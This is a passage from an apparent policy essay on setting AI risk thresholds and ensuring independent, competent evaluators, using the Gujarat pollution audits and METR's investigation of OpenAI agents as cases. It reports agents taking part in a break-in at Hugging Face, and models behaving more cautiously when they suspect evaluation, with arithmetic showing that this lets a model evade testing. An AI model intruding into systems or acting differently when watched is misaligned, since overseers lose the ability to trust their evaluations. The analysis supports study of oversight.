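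$$\text{extra expected deaths} = \text{capable attackers} \times \text{rise in chance of success} \times \text{deaths per success}$$

All the figures here are invented. With 50 capable attackers, a rise of 0.002 in each one's chance of success and 10,000 deaths per success, the result is

$$50 \times 0.002 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

The model is ten times over the limit. The largest rise the law permits is

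$$\frac{100}{50 \times 10{,}000} = 0.0002$$

So the developer needs safeguards that remove nine-tenths of the help the model gives attackers. But nobody can count the attackers, and the verdict depends on how many the evaluator assumes:

| Capable attackers assumed | Extra expected deaths a year | Compared with the limit of 100 | Help that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | Exactly at the limit | None |
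| 50 | 1,000 | 10 times the limit | 90% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 100 times the limit | 99% |

Even when the legislature sets the limit, whoever chooses the estimated number of attackers can decide whether the model is cleared. An evaluator who assumes 5 attackers clears it as it stands, while one who assumes 500 requires nearly perfect safeguards, and both are applying the limit faithfully.

The other two inputs are also uncertain. If each of the three could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 37 deaths to 27,000. All three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction unless their errors share a cause, which they sometimes do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. But an AI model that is good at writing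 malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Accounting for such links takes a lot of work, because a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to consider.

People who agree completely about the uncertainty could still disagree about whether a model exceeds the limit. Suppose that a weaker model raises each attacker's chance of success by only 0.0001, and that everyone considers 5, 50 and 500 attackers equally likely. The extra deaths would then be 5, 50 or 500. The middle figure is within the limit, but the average of 185 is above it, and the worst case is five times the limit.

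Which figure the evaluator should use depends on how much worse it is to approve a dangerous model than to block a safe one, so more tests of the model would not settle the choice. Koessler and colleagues count that comparison among the value judgements behind any limit. The legislature could settle the choice by stating in law which figure to use.

Other value judgements can look like definitions. A limit that counts only deaths within 12 months would leave out deaths from a weapon that takes several years to develop. If the limit of 100 applied separately to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, a model could add 300 deaths in total and still comply. American rocket regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards. When they replaced these with a single limit, they set it at 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same.

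Meta's "uniquely enable" test, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires a similar choice. To judge whether a model's help is unique, Meta has to assume what attackers could do without it. The more it assumes they could do, the less often a model will reach the threshold.

### Direct and indirect use

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two ways to use a risk threshold. In direct use, someone estimates a model's risk before release and compares the estimate with the threshold. In indirect use, someone derives capability thresholds from the risk threshold in advance, and testers need only compare a model's test results with those.

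Different people make the hidden choices in each case. In direct use, the assessor estimates the number of attackers while a finished model awaits release, and may know which estimate would allow that release. Unless the law gives this job to someone else, the assessor will probably work for the developer.

In indirect use, the estimate enters earlier, when the risk modeller turns 100 deaths into a rise of 0.0002 and then into a test score. This has the advantage that the modeller may not know which products the estimate will affect, and others can dispute it before anyone's release depends on it. But the assumption is then easy to forget. A tester might report that a model scored 62 against a threshold of 70 without knowing that the threshold was calculated for 50 attackers. If the number of attackers doubled, the threshold would become too lax.

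Campos and colleagues describe how to make the conversion with a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The experts could be asked which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Success at that task would serve as the capability threshold. The experts' choice of task would determine which models needed safeguards, even though they would not choose the tolerable level.

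American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds indirectly, when they decide whether power plants need new general safety requirements. For AI, Koessler and colleagues say risk thresholds should, for now, inform decisions but not determine them. A company might keep a capability threshold even though it appears to allow too much risk, because the model has large benefits or the risk estimate seems unreliable. This flexibility is reasonable while estimates are poor, but it leaves the value judgement to the company. A regulator could require companies to get its approval for such exceptions.

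### Are the estimates good enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to basing policy on such probabilities at all. They argue that a forecaster can support a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Car insurers have records of past accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. In their view, forecasters of human extinction caused by AI have neither comparable cases nor a good theory, so they have to guess.

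Experts' guesses about the risk of extinction from AI differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. Track records cannot show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with an otherwise identical one who never gives a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better. They conclude that governments cannot use such figures to justify burdensome restrictions, because a state owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it limits.

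The objection is strongest for extinction, but many thresholds concern smaller and more familiar harms. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) points out that cyber intrusions, for example, are common enough to produce statistics. But Jackson and colleagues find serious problems even there. Records of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's contribution, and small changes in an assumption can alter a risk model's conclusions. Nobody can check predictions of an unprecedented catastrophe against past cases. Most risk models also cover only some of the routes to harm, so their totals may be too low. That is a particular problem for a safety limit, which calls for something closer to a worst-case estimate.

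At the Paris session, some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975, the first large-scale use of two methods for tracing how a complex system could fail. Its analysts broke a catastrophic accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the results, which they could begin doing without a long record of reactor disasters.

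This is a good reason to start estimating AI risks now, but the first estimates may be inaccurate. Engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose model has uses that nobody has listed, and attackers change their methods when defenders respond.

A government can therefore accept the objection and still set a limit, provided it does not treat a single estimate as decisive. If it waits for better numbers, companies will still release models based on their own judgements, which may be no better founded and are harder for the public to examine.

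Lohn would ask experts to state how much is unknown about a harm, as well as how strong the evidence is for and against it. Two experts might both put the probability of a catastrophe at 25% for very different reasons. One is 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it will not. The other is 0.1% certain that it will happen and 0.3% certain that it will not, and regards the remaining 99.6% as unknown.

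A law that blocked a model only if the certainty of harm exceeded 10% would block it on the confident expert's evidence and allow it on the uncertain expert's. A law that required at least 50% certainty of no harm would do the reverse. Choosing between these laws means deciding whether the public or the developer should bear the consequences of ignorance, and experts on AI have no special authority over that decision.

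### Bringing the hidden choices into the open

Publishing the assumptions behind a verdict would at least show which parts of it are judgements. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose requiring developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and having outside experts review the justifications. One such assumption is that the testers drew out everything the model can do. Another is that a model that fails a test task would also fail the dangerous task that the test represents. Development would have to stop if the justifications were inadequate.

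Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified. Depending on how strict they were, reviewers could therefore halt frontier development altogether or approve nearly all of it. They would be setting the tolerable level themselves unless the law specified how much justification was enough.

Some assumptions are also too sensitive to publish in full, such as an intelligence estimate of how many groups want a biological weapon. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured sharing general findings widely and details only with trusted technical bodies. In the invented example, a regulator could announce that the model passes only if there are no more than five capable attackers. The public could then judge how easily the verdict could change without seeing the intelligence behind it.

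A regulator could also fix the method of estimation in public before anyone tests the model. It might have intelligence agencies estimate the number of attackers, evaluators estimate how much the model raises their chance of success, and health agencies estimate the deaths per successful attack, so that no single assessor could steer the total. According to Jackson and colleagues, thresholds set in advance will probably need simpler and more repeatable risk models than exploratory research does. The workshop's participants generally wanted new evidence, such as a novel attack campaign, to trigger updates, rather than a fixed schedule alone.

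Using several risk models would help show how much the results depend on each model's assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of yearly damage but still show the same safeguards reducing it most. Such results are enough to choose between safeguards, but not to determine whether a developer is within a limit of 100 deaths.

Safety margins protect against errors that remain. Suppose the regulator in the example assumes 50 attackers but applies a margin of ten, so that developers must keep estimated deaths below 10 instead of 100. The permitted rise falls to 0.00002. If there turn out to be 500 attackers, the expected toll is 100 deaths, which is what the legislature allowed. If there are only 5, the expected toll is one death, and developers have met a standard a hundred times stricter than necessary.

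The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements in a model's abilities and attackers getting round safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would make the margin larger where measurement is less accurate and where the harm is more severe. Experts can estimate the likely error, but deciding how much of it to guard against is again a choice between two kinds of mistake. The body that sets the limit should therefore also set the margin, or at least the rule for calculating it.

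The people exposed to the risk can help with the value judgements without knowing anything about attackers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests surveying them, or inferring their preferences from their behaviour. Some regulators have looked at the risks people accept when driving, but drivers choose to drive and benefit directly, so they might not accept the same risk from a company's model. A survey could cover that difference, as well as whether some groups deserve extra protection, which American rules for oil and gas facilities already give people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

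Consultation is most important for harms with no agreed unit, such as damage to fundamental rights or to the information people rely on. The public can choose a tolerable number of deaths and leave specialists to estimate the risk. But specialists can't measure these other harms until someone decides what counts as worse, so the value judgement is largely inseparable from the measurement.

### Testing the split

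A regulator could test how well the split works by giving several teams the same model, test results and published method, and asking each to estimate the extra deaths. The developer could choose one team, a civil society group another and a government agency a third. The legislature's choice of limit would decide the verdict only if all the estimates fell on the same side of it. Estimates ranging from 37 deaths to 27,000 could fall on both sides, and the verdict would then depend on which team was chosen.

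Only some of the teams should know the limit before they start. If the informed teams' estimates tended to fall just below the limit, their preferred verdict would probably have influenced their measurement. The regulator would have to choose a trial limit for this exercise because, as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes, nobody has yet published an authoritative set of thresholds.

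Agreement would not prove the teams right, since they might share a mistake. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of uplift studies before adding those results to the model. This would test the estimated rise in an attacker's chance of success, but not the estimated number of attackers. For cyberattacks, better incident records might eventually let researchers check the estimated total too.

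The 2022 forecasting tournament gives some reason for doubt. Its participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money offered for success, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview that went beyond AI. However, each forecaster used their own method to estimate the chance of extinction. Teams that used a common method to estimate a narrower risk might agree much more closely, particularly in cybersecurity, where they would have more evidence.

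## Whether the checkers can be independent and competent

Comparing several teams' estimates would reveal little if the developer had influenced all the teams. A developer can influence a team by paying it or by controlling what it may examine or publish. An independent team would still need enough skill and computing power to test the model properly.

An evaluator can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI controlled which data METR saw.

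### Who pays

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

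The experiment covered 473 plants. About half continued under the old system, and the others got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

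Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

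Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, and they warn that the results may not apply to other industries. AI differs from the Gujarat case in three ways that call for caution. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, while AI evaluators often have neither. Its regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave owners a reason to clean up once the audits became accurate. And 42 audit firms took part in the first year, while far fewer organisations can test a frontier model. The experiment is strong evidence that the way an auditor is hired and paid can distort its findings, but weaker evidence that the same package would be enough for AI.

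Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. An AI evaluator with few possible clients could feel this pressure strongly, because losing one might cost it much of its income.

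### What OpenAI let METR see and publish

An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer for access. In July and August 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in detail.

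The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI requested one of them, on whether the design of the cyber test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how that behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective and whether its planned repairs would work. METR had wanted full investigations of such incidents to cover root causes and planned repairs. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months. The narrower investigation established basic facts quickly, but it left out much of what a regulator would need to judge whether OpenAI was keeping the risk acceptably low.

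OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which they confirmed covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. OpenAI cooperated, but if it had stopped after two days, the investigators could only have reported that their evidence was incomplete.

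OpenAI also had considerable control over publication. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. It allowed them to publish 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to its comments. In exchange, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

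Wijk and colleagues stand by those conclusions, but they acknowledge that METR relies on good relationships with companies and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in the future. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Wanting to be invited back puts an unpaid evaluator under some of the same pressure that a paid auditor faces to keep a client.

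METR had more editorial freedom in its May 2026 report on risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR, the companies decided which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI about new reporting and research suggesting that the company might have limited the audit of the break-in. In their account, the investigators confirm there were limits but also praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data on request.

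### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need people inside the company who can explain its records. About a month after METR's report, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's response to the break-in.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

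Korbak gives a different account. He says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

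Contact with METR does not seem to explain all three dismissals. Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given that access for recruiting. Balesni's disputed contacts appear to have been about an effort to get several companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring.

The public evidence does not show which account of Korbak's dismissal is right. A company has a legitimate interest in punishing leaks, and an employee could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear at the time. If employees cannot tell what they may share, cautious ones will share less, and evaluators may never learn what they missed.

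Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not end that work, and on 16 November it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess OpenAI's safety work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its part as six weeks on site, reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

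The fear about restricted access may have been more justified. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees but welcomes the pilot, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to run one. The criticism does not show that the dismissals caused the restrictions, and the pilot may still give evaluators more access than they had before.

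### Designing a test and being able to run it

METR also depended on OpenAI for computing power. It used about $400,000 of free credits during the six days, which few evaluators could have paid for themselves. OpenAI eventually raised METR's processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute.

The problem is worse for evaluators in poorer countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. It distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. A team with only design authority can choose good questions but may be unable to repeat the test when a new model appears.

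One example is Uhura, a set of tests designed by the African research community Masakhane. The team tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' commercial services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues rate Uhura as partially independent. They rate only two projects as highly independent, and both teams controlled their infrastructure as well as their design. One of these projects was SAfriSenti, in South Africa, which used university hardware, rented computers and volunteers, and had no outside funding.

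Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The more informative finding is that control of the design alone never gave a team more than partial independence. Computing power was not always the main obstacle. European researchers ran a study of ultrasound scans from five African countries on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but the African hospitals contributed scans without designing or analysing the study.

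Most of the projects tested language skills or medical knowledge, which usually takes much less computing power than checking a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. None of them documented access to a proprietary model before its release. A government that relied on similar projects to check a threshold would get its answer after the developer had released the model.

Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by the ten-member international network of AI safety institutes, to see whether the pattern was specific to Africa. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Kenya was one of four institutes besides the leaders that contributed substantially to the design, and the only one of the four with no record of running a model.

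Kenya had a larger role than in an earlier exercise, when it mainly annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. It brought local risks into the test, but others still supplied the scoring methods. Automated scoring was least reliable for Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi. The Kenyan institute was therefore well placed to notice errors in the Kiswahili scores but had little control over the scoring system.

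National income does not fully explain which countries ran the models, because Canada, like Kenya, is not recorded as running one in any of the three exercises. The documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose this role or had no alternative. Either way, joining an international test does not by itself enable a country to check a developer's claims.

### Whether evaluators can keep up with the models

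Evaluators need methods that work as well as money, access and computers. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is still no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. If he is right, a team of three could not audit a frontier developer in six days, however skilled its members.

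The amount of evidence is also a problem. Many of the transcripts METR reviewed ran to millions of tokens, so its investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Agents running the same model had taken part in the break-in. The investigators found that it made mistakes, including reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of data, and that it often accepted the other agents' view of events uncritically. They saw no sign that it had lied but could not rule it out. They also concluded that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. A model from another developer could have reduced the risk of shared bias, if OpenAI had been willing to let it read confidential transcripts.

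Models may also behave differently during a test. Krywko reports an August 2026 study in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI developer. Older models sometimes mentioned in their visible reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer models did not.

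Even a small average effect could matter for a rare and dangerous behaviour. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.1% of tasks where it suspects a test. If an evaluator runs 500 independent tests, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.61$$

If the model behaved as it does in ordinary use, that chance would be about 1 in 24,000. Even an honest evaluator would therefore probably clear a model that misbehaves once in every 50 ordinary tasks. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it does not expect to be watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real use does not let evaluators anticipate new problems. A developer could both test a model and sample its real use, but waiting for evidence from real use would be too risky for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

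Sometimes evaluators can only review the developer's work. When OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model, it first trained the model further to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI then asked outsiders to examine its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because repeating it would have taken so many resources. Reviewers can catch a poor method this way but are less likely to catch a false result.

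Better access helps evaluators. METR (2026) said that the breadth and depth of its May risk report let it reach a conclusion about the size of the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR was describing its own work to its funders, but the claim is plausible because earlier evaluators often could not see what safeguards a company used internally. Skilled evaluators can therefore check a good deal today, though they cannot yet give the assurance that a pollution auditor can give by measuring emissions from a chimney.

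### Weighing the remedies

Random assignment weakens the link between an evaluator's findings and its future work. If one of four evaluators were lenient, a developer could choose that one every time, but would get it only a quarter of the time under random assignment. The evaluators would need similar skills, because a cyber specialist may be of little use in a biological test. The rules would also have to restrict other work from the developer, which could be used to reward a favourable evaluator.

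Pooled fees address payment and part of the shortage of computing power. Twenty investigations that each used as much computing as METR's would cost about $8 million a year in credits. Eight developers sharing this equally would each pay $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. Staff would cost more, but the total would probably still be affordable. The fund could also pay for institutes such as Kenya's to run their own tests. But developers could still refuse to give testers access to unreleased models.

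Accreditation mainly addresses competence. It can also exclude evaluators with obvious conflicts of interest, but it does not ensure honesty, since the dishonest auditors in Gujarat were already certified. The experts in the survey conducted with the OECD preferred accredited third parties as checkers, and they may have expected more from accreditation than it can achieve alone. An accrediting authority would also have to define competence while evaluation methods are unsettled. It could start by requiring evaluators to find dangerous abilities that it had hidden in a test model.

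Repeating some of the evaluators' tests would make accreditation more effective. If an authority repeats a share $q$ of reports at random, an evaluator that falsifies $n$ of them has this chance of having at least one checked:

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

A Gujarat audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If each report had a 20% chance of being checked, a team that falsified all 15 would face at least one check about 96% of the time. For an AI evaluator that falsified two reports a year, the chance would be only 36%. To raise it to 96%, the authority would have to repeat the evaluations behind about four in five reports. That is feasible when there are few reports, but the authority would need nearly the same access and skills as the evaluators.

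Accreditation rules that excluded anyone with recent ties to a developer would create the same recruitment problem as the independence rule for the proposed European taskforce. OpenAI's pilot instead uses conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. This seems a reasonable compromise while evaluators are scarce, as long as someone other than the developer enforces the rules.

**Legal rights of access** would let an evaluator insist on seeing unreleased models, internal records and the data behind a company's conclusions. They should also cover interviews. Chiodo says that an auditor given a million documents can get no more done than one given none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. Stationing evaluators permanently inside the company would make interviews easier, but Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture",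 because the evaluators might come to see things as the staff do. Rotating them regularly would reduce this danger, though they would know the company less well. The FRONTIER Act's proposed fines for refusing access would make such a right enforceable.

**Protection for evaluators** mainly concerns their freedom to publish. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a legal safe harbour. A law could forbid developers to retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, but it would also need a rule on redactions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that outside evaluators working inside the company should be able to publish their findings. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding that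 was merely unfavourable. However, a damaging finding often depends on proprietary details. A regulator with security clearance could settle disputes over redactions and, if a detail had to remain secret, publish a summary of its significance.

The protection should extend to the employees whom evaluators rely on. A law could list what staff may tell an accredited evaluator and forbid companies from punishing anyone who stays within that list. A company could still dismiss an employee who leaked other secrets, but the company and its staff would know the rules before the first interview.
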